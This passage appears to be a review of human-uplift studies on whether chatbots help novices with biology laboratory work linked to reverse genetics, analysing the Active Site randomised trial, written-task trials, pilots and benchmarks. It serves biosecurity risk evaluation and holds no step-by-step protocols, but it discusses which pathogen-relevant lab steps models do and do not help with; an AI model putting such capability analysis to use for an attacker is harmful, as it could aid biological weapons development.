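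The same ten people gave nearly 400 answers across six of the eight task sets, so the study covers a good range of questions but very few people. If the gain from using models varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the average gain for ten people can't fall below 15/√10, or about 5 points, however many questions each person answers. The gains on the virology and pathogen tests are large enough to be distinguishable from zero even with an error of that size, but ten people are too few to show how much the gain varies in the wider population. Some participants in the study had previously tested language models or written prompts for them.

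The coding results also depend on few people, with about 15 doing each task. If the fragment task was pass or fail, its scores of 77.8% and 16.7% would match seven successes out of nine and one out of six, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time.

Other problems probably matter less. Participants found a few questions from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam online, but the virology and pathogen results don't depend on either benchmark. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through the study, and the researchers added it to the available models. Only 11% of participants used it, and it had no significant effect on the results.

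The Long-Form Virology result is harder to interpret. All the human participants received the published paper on which the problem was based. Zhang and colleagues think this removed most of the advantage of having a model, because participants no longer had to find the right source. They may be right, but the study had no group without the paper for comparison, and with about 15 people it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The instructions to participants also left out a required section of the last part, so comparisons between people and models on this task are unreliable.

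Scale AI writes that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks, but the longest and most complex task had no gap in the models' favour. If the explanation of the paper's results is correct, models from 2025 mainly helped novices find and digest information. That help would matter less to an attacker with months to read the literature than to someone with an afternoon.

### What a trial with an answer key can show

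Trials with an answer key are cheap because they need no laboratory, and a computer can mark most of the questions instead of a panel of experts. Zhang and colleagues paid participants $28 an hour for the written tasks and $50 for the coding tasks. Based on the study's figures, wages would have totalled about $44,000 if every participant had used all the time allowed. Writing the questions costs more, but researchers can reuse them.

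Researchers can also repeat this kind of trial when a new model comes out, using the same questions and new participants. METR (2026) notes that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. A trial of this kind is more likely to fit. Each repeat still needs its own internet-only arm, since the web changes and participants differ. The questions also become less useful as models improve. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, describes many biology benchmarks as pretty much saturated, meaning that models already score near the top. A trial on such a benchmark could still measure how much of a model's knowledge reaches the user, but not further improvement in the model.

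These trials can show whether models help people reach correct answers, on which kinds of question, and how far people fall short of the model they are using. Like benchmarks, they don't test whether a novice would know what to ask or could carry out the work. When participants choose from a list of statements, the list supplies much of what they would otherwise have to work out, and one participant with only internet access answered mainly by elimination. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, 5.2% of novices with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

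Performance on computer-based tasks would matter more if somebody else did the laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* gives the example of a novice who designs an experiment with AI and sends it to trained staff or an automated laboratory. Long-Form Virology is the task in the study most like that design work, and it is the one on which models did not help.

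## Trials in a working laboratory

Very few studies have had novices do the laboratory work themselves. The largest, a trial by Hong and colleagues, had 153 participants, while earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer. It ran from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that measures what frontier models can do in synthetic biology. Novices with models were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks than those without them. The result surprised many experts, but so few people in either group finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

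### How the Active Site trial worked

The researchers recruited adults from the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. Half studied a biological science and a third studied another science or engineering, so many knew some biology despite having little lab experience. They attended 39 four-hour sessions, five days a week for eight weeks, and earned an hourly wage plus a bonus on completion.

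An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the model arm and 76 to the internet-only arm. People in the model arm could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series, and switch between them. These versions ran without safety classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous biological content. GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so participants in this arm mostly used models from the first half of 2025.

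The internet-only arm had search engines, videos, textbooks and research databases. Firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Participants in both arms could read online forums but not post questions, and they had no email or messaging, so they couldn't ask other people for help. Four people in the internet-only arm later admitted using AI once or occasionally, but excluding them didn't change any conclusion. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using language models before random assignment.

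Nobody taught the participants any biology. Each task came as a goal with no method, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. There were five tasks:

- micropipetting, which means measuring out tiny volumes of liquid accurately
- cell culture, in which participants kept human cells alive and multiplying over several generations
- molecular cloning, in which they assembled pieces of DNA into two plasmids (small rings of DNA)
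- virus production, in which they got human cells to make a harmless virus
- RNA quantification, in which they measured how much RNA a sample contained

Together the tasks resemble reverse genetics, the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

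The scientists who judged the samples did not know which participants had a chatbot, though the participants themselves did. Each participant worked under a pseudonym such as "Wise Wolf". Two couriers with no part in the design or analysis collected the samples, and staff mixed samples from both arms before testing them. Blinding matters less for a machine's cell count than for the graded plans in written trials, but it also kept the statisticians from shaping the analysis to fit the result.

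The researchers registered the main outcome and a one-sided test before the study began. They registered the full analysis plan after the work had started but before they learned who was in which arm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the work, was one of three funders. It and another funder, Sentinel Bio, had seats on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design.

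### What the participants achieved

Four people in the model arm and five in the internet-only arm completed all three core tasks.

| Success rate, everyone randomised | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
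| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

The model arm did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant. It did worse on cloning, which largely decided the main outcome. Fourteen people in the model arm produced the virus, but only four of them completed the whole sequence, compared with nine and five in the internet-only arm. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so those who produced the virus but didn't complete the sequence must have failed at cloning. In the chat logs, models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials, which may explain the model arm's trouble with cloning.

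The best evidence that models helped comes from cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes and did not correct for multiple comparisons, because they regard each task as a separate skill. With the Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used for GPT-4, the threshold would have been 0.0125, and the result would not have been significant. The researchers had also first registered a z-test, but switched to Fisher's exact test before they knew the results because the z-test is unreliable when successes are rare. The simplest form of the z-test would have given a P value of about 0.04 for cell culture among everyone randomised. The difference is therefore borderline, and its statistical significance depends on which reasonable analysis is used.

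Participants with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02) and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Half of the model arm had succeeded by day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet-only arm. Differences in speed on the later tasks were too small or uncertain to mean much, partly because few people finished those tasks.

Each task also had an easier milestone. For cell culture, 75.3% of the model arm reached it, compared with 64.5% of the internet-only arm. The figures were 18.2% and 9.2% for RNA quantification, and 28.6% and 23.7% for cloning. For virus production, they were about 13% in both arms. None of these differences was significant either.

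Hong and colleagues then broke the four main tasks (all but micropipetting) into 22 steps, from starting the task to final success. The share of participants who reached a given step was higher in the model arm than in the other arm for 21 of the 22 steps, the exception being the last step of cloning. Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception. These results are weaker evidence than they would be if the steps were independent, because the same people take the steps in sequence and an early lead on a task can carry through to every later step.

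Some of the steps also took little skill. Participants completed the first step by reporting that they had started the task. On three of the tasks, they completed the second by requesting materials, whether or not these were the right ones. A chatbot that always has a suggestion will get people through these steps. A statistical model that treats each person's furthest step as a single result gives more modest support for a benefit from AI. It estimates the probability that AI models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

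### What the pooled estimate adds

With only nine people completing the core sequence, the main comparison used very little of what happened in the laboratory. Across all five tasks there were 279 successes. Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a model that combines them, in roughly this form:

log(odds of success) = difficulty of the task + skill of the person + effect of AI access on that task

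The model includes a skill term because the same people tended to succeed at more than one task. In the internet-only arm, 11.8% of participants succeeded at virus production and 18.4% at cloning. If the two outcomes had been unrelated, only one or two people would have managed both, but five did. Without a skill term, the model would count several successes by one able person as if they came from several people.

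The last term pools the five tasks by treating the effects of AI access on them as different but related, as if each came from a common distribution. The estimate for a task with few successes then depends partly on the results for the other tasks. Pooling moves the estimate for cloning up towards the rest, and moves the estimates for virus production and RNA quantification, which are high but very uncertain, down.

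For a "typical" reverse genetics task outside the study, the Bayesian model gives a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that interval. The estimated probability that AI access helps at all is 85.5%. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), even though the observed ratio was 0.79, because the estimate also takes into account the better results on individual tasks.

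The figure of 1.42 applies to one task. For a sequence of three tasks, the model's estimate is 1.32. Cubing 1.42 would overstate the gain, giving nearly threefold, because people who succeed at one task often succeed at the next.

A simple count gives a smaller effect. The 77 people in the model arm completed 150 of a possible 385 tasks, or 39%, while the internet-only arm completed 129 of 380, or 34%, so the ratio is about 1.15. This count gives a lot of weight to micropipetting, where so many people succeeded without AI that the ratio could not have exceeded 1.29. The pooled model gives more weight to the harder tasks, which seems right for a question about difficult laboratory work, but this makes its estimate depend more on its assumptions.

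The main assumption is that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform estimates for another. The data provide little evidence on this. Hong and colleagues compared versions of the model by how well each predicted results it had not seen, on a score where higher is better. The version that treated effects on different tasks as related scored −309.0 and the version that treated them as separate scored −310.8, which is practically a tie. Leaving out individual skill lowered the score to about −363. If AI is good at explaining cell culture and poor at working with DNA sequences, as seems likely from the logs, pooling the tasks overstates how much it helped with cloning.

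The pooled analysis is also weaker evidence because it is post hoc, meaning that the researchers chose it after seeing the results. Five tasks can be combined in many sensible ways, and a researcher who can see the data may unintentionally favour one that shows something interesting. P-values and intervals don't account for the other analyses that could have been run. Hong and colleagues reduce this concern by publishing their code and showing that three other versions of the statistical model gave similar pooled estimates. An effect of around 1.4 is a reasonable best guess for mid-2025 AI models. To confirm it, a new trial would have to name the pooled estimate as its main outcome in advance.

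### Why the trial was less informative than planned

Hong and colleagues based the size of the trial on pilot simulations of the core tasks. They expected 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the model arm to complete the sequence. If those rates were right, a trial with about 75 people in each arm would have 90% power to detect the difference.

| Success rate | Internet only, planned | Internet only, observed | With models, planned | With models, observed |
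|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53.0% | 55.3% | 58.0% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42.0% | 11.8% | 63.0% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The estimates for cloning and virus production were far too high. Hong and colleagues also write that novices did much better at cell culture than anticipated, although the internet-only rate almost matched their planning figure. They may mean that novices did better than people generally expect at a skill usually learned from a mentor. Outsiders were also too optimistic about the sequence. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists, whose forecasts of the success rate came to 12% without models and 27% with them.

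In the internet-only arm, five novices (6.6%) completed the sequence. If models had raised the completion rate to about 12.3%, an odds ratio of 2, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. For an odds ratio of 3, the chance would have been 73%. The model arm needed 13 completions for a significant result, about two and a half times the rate in the internet-only arm. A trial would need around 440 people in each arm to have a 90% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.

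Cell culture was a much better test because about half the participants succeeded. The same odds ratio of 2 would have raised the success rate from 55% to 71%, and a trial of this size would detect that increase about two-thirds of the time.

The interval for the main outcome runs from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase, so "no significant difference" doesn't mean that models made no difference. The lower rate in the model arm doesn't suggest that models did harm either, because one or two lucky participants could change the result, as Active Site points out. With two more successes, the model arm would have been ahead, at 7.8% against 6.6%.

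The trial gives good evidence against a large effect in percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse with models to 6.9 points better. This excludes both the gain of more than 21 points that the researchers had planned for and the 15-point gain in the forecasts. If the internet-only rate of about seven in 100 was about right, the data are compatible with at most 13 or 14 novices in 100 completing the sequence with mid-2025 models. The result should reduce worry that chatbots had already made this work easy for most science students, but it is much weaker evidence against a doubling of success among a small number of able novices.

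### What the tasks left out

Participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory and could request what they needed from stock, whereas a real attacker would first have to set up a laboratory and obtain materials. The researchers also kept the tasks separate, partly for safety, and made the cloning simpler than it usually is. They supplied the DNA for making the virus, so participants could attempt that task without having succeeded at cloning. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that even the successful participants could complete a whole reverse genetics project unaided.

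Other features probably made the tasks harder than they would be for a determined attacker. Participants had 156 hours, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for advice. RNA quantification became available only at session 23. An attacker with a year to work might recover from failures that ended a participant's chances here. Over that year, the advantage of having a model could grow as people learned to use it better, or shrink as people with only the internet caught up.

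The order of the tasks makes some individual results hard to interpret. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, 53 in the model arm and 42 in the other. Among them, 26% and 21% produced the virus, a ratio of 1.23, compared with 1.54 among everyone randomised. Part of the apparent gain in virus production may therefore come from the gain in cell culture. The lower ratio isn't a reliable estimate either, because the people who succeeded at cell culture are no longer a randomly assigned group.

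The researchers changed several thresholds during and after the study. On the second day, when few people were passing the pipetting test, they added an easier standard for moving on, and after ten days they let everyone through. They lowered the amount of DNA required for cloning before anyone had submitted a sample. After the study ended, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth, because participants had received too little DNA to reach the original amount. They made that change before they knew who was in which arm, so they are unlikely to have deliberately favoured either one. But the change means that the rates of 11.8% and 18.2% apply to an easier task than the one they registered.

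### The smaller pilots

The pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos had ten participants, all employees of the laboratory with no bench experience. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The task was to get bacteria to produce a particular protein, which took about three days. Participants who failed could try a second time.

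After the first attempt, three people in the model group had finished the procedure, compared with one in the internet group. After the second, four had finished in the model group and three in the internet group. The researchers detected the protein in samples from three people in the model group and two in the internet group, so one person in each group had finished without making a detectable product. Nearly everyone completed the first day's work. The groups differed on the second day, when three of five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the four still working without it.

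An expert offered help to anyone who got stuck, because the researchers wanted each person to complete as much as possible. This helped show where people had trouble, but it weakens the comparison, because a person without a model might get from the expert what the other group got from ChatGPT. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that the task didn't separate the groups well and that the expert's help may explain why the internet group did so well. They describe the results as consistent with uplift, but with groups this small, the results are also consistent with no uplift.

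Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) mentions an even smaller pilot from 2024. Eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left Claude little room to improve the results. The company has not published success rates or described the procedures, so outsiders can't tell how easy they were.

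Anthropic drew a different lesson from this pilot, that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think. The Active Site trial partly supports this. More than half of the novices with only the internet learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher, and more than three-quarters passed the pipetting test. Yet fewer than one in five managed cloning or virus production. People seem able to learn single techniques from videos and practice, but struggle when a task requires many correct choices in a row. Their ability to learn single techniques this way is worrying whether or not AI adds anything, because it means novices start with more ability than a security analyst might assume.

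### Trials with newer models or trained participants

By October 2026, no research group appeared to have published a randomised laboratory trial with models released in 2026. The newest models in the Active Site trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out well before the Claude Mythos models. Hong and colleagues caution that their results do not estimate the worst case. They note that AI systems built specifically for biology have since appeared, and that these make fewer errors in the kind of sequence analysis participants had trouble with.

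Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study and refining its method, but it has not announced a date or named the models it would test. Luca Righetti of METR, who co-authored the trial, wants in-depth trials about every six months so that developers can check their quicker tests against them. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He suggests that if researchers ever needed constant evidence, they could keep a trial open and recruit new participants as each model comes out. The 2025 trial would then serve as a baseline.

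The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done its own laboratory work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". This could be important, but the quoted sentence doesn't compare them with people who had only the internet. In the best-known result from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute tested some AI-written protocols in a laboratory and found that they could work, but this did not test whether the non-experts could carry out their own. It says it aims to publish more of its research on how using models affects success in the laboratory.

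A larger gap is that no published randomised trial appears to have tested whether frontier models help experienced biologists with laboratory work, although PhD-level biologists have taken part in several written trials. Active Site sees room to extend its method to PhD students, chemical synthesis and specialised tools for designing biological molecules, but it has announced no such trial. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to run than his was. Experts are harder to recruit, and when a team is trying to make something new, there is no established result to check its work against. He argues that researchers should begin piloting such trials now, while there is still time to correct mistakes.

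## What participants' records show about why models did not help more

In the Active Site trial, software logged participants' prompts, web searches and screen time, and participants kept lab notebooks and filled in surveys. These records can help explain why the models didn't help more.

One explanation is that text can't teach hands-on skill. A chatbot can describe healthy cells, but a novice still has to recognise them under a microscope. If this was the main obstacle, a new trial with better models would find little more uplift than the first one, except on work done at a computer.

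The models may also have given wrong advice, and even careful novices who followed it would then fail. If so, newer models should help similar novices much more, mainly at the steps where the 2025 models made mistakes.

A third explanation is that the models could have given good advice but participants didn't know how to get it. They may have left out information the model needed or accepted a doubtful answer. In that case, more knowledgeable models wouldn't increase uplift unless participants became better at using them or the models handled poor prompts better.

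### How participants used the models

Hong and colleagues report that participants in the model arm used the chatbots regularly, sending an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes of a four-hour session. They searched the web less than the internet-only arm did and spent more time with the models than on any single website. But use varied widely, with participants' totals over the eight weeks ranging from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

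About 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photo is one of the few ways to show a chatbot what is happening at the bench. The true share may be lower because the count excludes images sent to Claude.

Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful. Hong and colleagues could test this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks.

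| Difference between participants (one standard deviation) | Odds ratio for success at cell culture (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| More text exchanged with models per session, model arm | 1.39 (0.71–2.73) |
| More images uploaded, model arm | 0.95 (0.59–1.52) |
| More prior experience with language models, model arm | 0.78 (0.46–1.31) |
| Higher score on a nonverbal reasoning test, both arms | 1.91 (1.24–2.94) |

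Hong and colleagues say that these results are evidence against a simple relationship in which more use brings more success, but the evidence is weak. The interval for text exchanged includes more than a doubling of the odds of success, and nobody randomly assigned participants to use the models a lot or a little. People who are stuck ask more questions, so the comparison could hide a real benefit from heavier use.

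Cell culture is also a poor test of whether participants had trouble getting good advice. In the chat logs, they usually got step-by-step instructions for it easily. Skill with chatbots would probably matter more in cloning, where participants had to give the model long DNA sequences and check what it did with them.

In exit surveys, participants in both arms most often named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People in the model arm could split their votes among several chatbots, so the survey doesn't show that YouTube helped more than all the models together. Hong and colleagues suggest that sterile technique and what healthy cells look like are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, which seems likely.

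Participants with models also became less confident between week 2 and week 8 that the models were helping, while those in the internet-only arm became more convinced that a model would have helped them. The two arms reported similar effort and frustration, so the tasks don't seem to have felt harder to people with models. Their loss of confidence fits all three explanations, because people could be disappointed by a chatbot if it gave wrong answers, if it couldn't show them how to hold a pipette, or if they couldn't explain their problem to it clearly enough.

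### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many experts find it reassuring that text can teach only so much. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* makes the usual argument that a textbook alone can't teach someone to work out why a delicate virology experiment failed and fix the next one. On this view, a novice with excellent instructions would still fail because they lack tacit knowledge.

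Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers too many different things. They cite a classification with three types. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, "somatic" knowledge is muscle memory, and "communal" knowledge belongs to a team whose members have learned to work together. For judging risk, though, they think it matters more how long a skill takes to learn and whether a dangerous project needs it. They offer these estimates:

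| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques such as pipetting and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures such as contamination | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no documentation covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues at SecureBio accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but they object to treating basic lab work as equally hard. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that 7,500 students, some still at school, compete each year in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. These figures show that many people learn lab work with teachers and equipment, but not that someone working alone would. The novices in the Active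 Site trial who learned cell culture from the internet alone are better evidence on that point.

The estimates in the table are professional judgements, but they fit the trial fairly well. Participants spent the equivalent of about four full-time weeks in the laboratory, which is enough to learn manual techniques but barely enough to learn to run a long protocol or recognise common failures. Some may have failed because they ran out of time to practise.

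The results across tasks are harder to reconcile with the idea that text can't teach hands-on skill. If that were the main problem, models should have helped least with the tasks that need the most manual skill. Yet they seem to have helped most with cell culture, which depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise reports signs of modest help on tasks involving tacit knowledge. The models had more trouble choosing DNA and materials for cloning, which takes no manual skill.

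This doesn't prove that the chatbots taught participants the hand movements, because people in the model arm could also watch videos. They may have learned the movements from YouTube and the order of the steps from a chatbot. A real attacker could also use both, so the limits of text are less reassuring than they seem.

### What the notebooks show about cloning

The cloning task offers the best chance to separate bad advice from poor hands-on skill, because participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list of 17, and a suitable method for joining them, before they started the bench work. A model with the right information could in principle make those choices for them.

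Of the 77 people in the model arm, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requests counted as correct under the original coding. Only 12 people went on to make both plasmids, so most of the failures seemed to have happened during the lab work.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, found that this coding was too generous. Many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but someone who requests half the list may well get the right pieces without knowing which they are. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore used the lab notebooks to check what each person had used in their last attempt.

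| Stage of the cloning task | People in the model arm |
|---|---|
| Randomly assigned | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Requested the correct materials, by the original coding | 56 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | 29 |
| Made both plasmids | 12 |

Of the people classed as having chosen correctly, 12 of 56 (21%) succeeded under the original coding and 12 of 29 (41%) under the new coding. Among the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 ended with a combination that could not have worked and 17 with a workable one. A further 17 people never requested any materials, some of them probably because they had left the study.

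Rodriguez and colleagues write that success at the hands-on step "could be as high as 41%", but this does not show that everyone would have reached that rate with correct advice. The 29 people who worked out the right combination were not a random sample. They may have been more careful or more able at the bench, and the other 31 might have failed at that step even with correct advice.

Coding people by their last attempt may also push the figure up. A participant could have started with a workable combination, failed at the bench and then switched to a wrong one. The new coding counts that person as having chosen badly, which removes a bench failure from the calculation. It removes no successes, because anyone who succeeded must have used a workable combination. Late switches to a workable combination create some bias in the other direction, because those participants had little time left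 to make it work. Even without these problems, 12 successes among 29 people would give a 95% interval of about 26% to 59%.

A rough calculation gives a range for how much correct advice on this one choice might have helped. Suppose all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable combination, instead of only 29. If none of the other 31 had succeeded at the bench, the model arm's total would have stayed at 12, or 16%. If they had succeeded as often as the 29 did, it would have been about 25, or 32%. In the internet-only arm, 18% succeeded at cloning, so correct advice could have changed nothing or raised the risk ratio to as much as about 1.8.

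Wrong advice from models can help explain why having one didn't make cloning easier, but not why cloning was so hard. Most people in the internet-only arm also failed at it, and nearly everyone in that arm worked without a chatbot.

The transcripts suggest that models probably contributed to many of the wrong choices in participants' notebooks, although participants could also have ignored good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Hong and colleagues found that people with models made their first request for cloning materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to request the correct ones. This is consistent with chatbots answering quickly and confidently whether or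 not they are right.

### How newer models compare

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the mid-2025 models made. The newer models also cope much better with badly written prompts. Torres has similarly observed that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences. If so, a new trial should find more uplift, at least in cloning, but no new participants have yet tried to follow the improved advice.

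The finding about poor prompts also makes it harder to separate wrong advice from poor use of the models. If a 2025 model answers correctly when an expert describes the problem fully but incorrectly when a novice describes it vaguely, the error could be blamed on the model or on the novice's prompt. A newer model that answers both prompts correctly would remove the problem either way, so higher uplift in the next trial would fit both explanations.

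SecureBio is not neutral in the wider dispute. It developed the Virology Capabilities Test and has argued publicly that lab inexperience is a weak safeguard, and Mak is an author of both that argument and the reanalysis. The recoding depends less on opinion, because it records which materials participants wrote in their notebooks, and another team with access to the notebooks could check it.

### What models still get wrong

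Models now give better advice on choosing DNA, but they may still lack good laboratory judgement. In *LabBench* (unrelated to the similarly named LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested five AI agents on decisions from real experiments in drug discovery and genomics. In each of the 20 tasks, the agent receives the records that a laboratory had at some point and must say what to do next. Reilly and colleagues mark the answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

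OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, and the other three agents met between 18% and 30%. Agents met 47% of the criteria that involved saying what a measurement was, but only 21% of those that involved choosing, committing to or ranking options. None of them met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

In one task, a compound had set off an unusually strong signal inside dying cells, but nobody had tested whether the signal was killing them. Four of the five agents designed the experiment that would settle this and then ranked it second. When Reilly and colleagues added a sentence telling GPT-6 Astra to rank first the experiment that could distinguish cause from correlation, its score rose from 4 out of 20 to 15. They tried similar one-sentence hints on four other decisions that every agent had got wrong, and GPT-6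 Astra got all four right.

Reilly and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge but doesn't reliably use it. This is encouraging for an expert, who may know what to point out, but much less so for a novice. The people who wrote the hints knew the right answer, and a novice who could write such a hint would already understand the most important part of the problem. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who collected oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, similarly says in the Hindustan Times article that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad.

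LabBench has some limitations. Each agent attempted each task once, so chance could explain some of the improvement with hints. A laboratory's actual decision isn't always the only sensible one. Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, which offers to produce such tasks for AI developers and so has a commercial interest in showing that agents still need them. The tasks also involve research decisions, which are harder than much of what the novices had to do.

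BioBasicsBench is closer to the novices' situation. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes it as 100 routine tasks that require an agent to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that older benchmarks use images and charts selected for scientific papers, which may leave out the ambiguity of everyday results. A novice with a blurry photo of unhealthy cells needs help interpreting ambiguous results like these. OpenAI reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra but says models still fall short in some areas. Independent results would be more convincing, since OpenAI is testing its own models.

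A second OpenAI benchmark, reported in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, suggests that choosing is also harder than explaining in medicinal chemistry. GPT-6 Astra was strongest at reconstructing molecules and explaining evidence, and had more trouble selecting compounds and predicting their properties. It earned 83.3% of the available credit on 99 problems, compared with 58.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are much higher than those on LabBench, perhaps partly because the problems come from published research that may have been in the models' training data.

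Developers have also begun to test whether a model can run laboratory work with little human help. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test by Sequitur Research of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. If a model could plan the work and check the results itself, a novice's skill at prompting would matter less, but a simulation can't show whether the novice would keep the cells alive.

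### How far the records separate the explanations

The records support different explanations for different tasks. In cloning, more of the known failures came from wrong choices of DNA and method than from bench work, so wrong advice probably hurt participants' results a good deal. It is much less clear how much of that advice would have been right if they had asked better questions. In cell culture, participants got usable instructions and seem to have benefited from them.

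Hands-on skill may have mattered more in virus production. Participants were given the DNA, so they had fewer choices to get wrong, yet about three-quarters of those in the model arm who qualified for this task failed. Their late start could also explain many of these failures.

A future trial could better separate the explanations by adding a third group that gets a correct protocol written by an expert and no chatbot. If this group failed about as often as everyone else, the problem would be hands-on skill or lack of time. If it did much better than people with models, the problem would be the advice. Researchers could then give the same model the novices' questions and an expert's versions of them to see how much of the bad advice came from poor prompts.

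Hindustan Times reported that Active Site plans to repeat the trial later in 2026. Even without a third group, the repeat could be informative if the researchers record what participants choose separately from what they manage to do at the bench. If newer models lead most people to a workable combination but no more than 41% of those people then succeed, hands-on skill will have become the main obstacle in cloning.

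## Trials in chemistry, medicine, persuasion and law

Biology has at least one large randomised trial in a working laboratory. Nobody appears to have published one in chemistry, although chemical weapons are among the dangers that AI developers test for. Medicine, persuasion and law have more trials, because doctors, law students and online volunteers are easier to recruit and their work is quicker to score. These trials don't involve dangerous tasks, but they show more clearly how much of a model's ability people can make use of.

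### The evidence on chemistry so far

In an early trial that included chemistry, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had two-person teams at two skill levels spend six hours planning a chemical or biological attack with or without Llama 3. Meta reported no significant uplift. The trial involved no laboratory work and was much shorter than RAND's, which gave teams seven weeks. Models have improved so much since then that the result is now mainly of historical interest.

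The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has mostly tested models on chemistry questions without a human user. Its experts, who had doctorates or similar experience, scored 48% on the chemistry questions and 38% on the biology questions. AISI says the best models now beat its experts by up to 60%. In chemistry, this must mean a score up to 60% higher than the experts', or at most about 77%, because adding 60 percentage points to 48% would exceed 100%. AISI has also said that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, but it's unclear from the sentence Transformer quotes whether any of those tasks were in chemistry.

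Gupta and colleagues criticise OpenAI's internal evaluations and Anthropic's assessments for relying on the judgment of expert red teams, with no control groups, random assignment or statistical thresholds set in advance. The criticism is unfair to Anthropic's biology work, which has included internet-only groups and a threshold ratio of 5. It seems fair to the chemistry work, because neither company appears to have published a chemistry trial with a comparison group.

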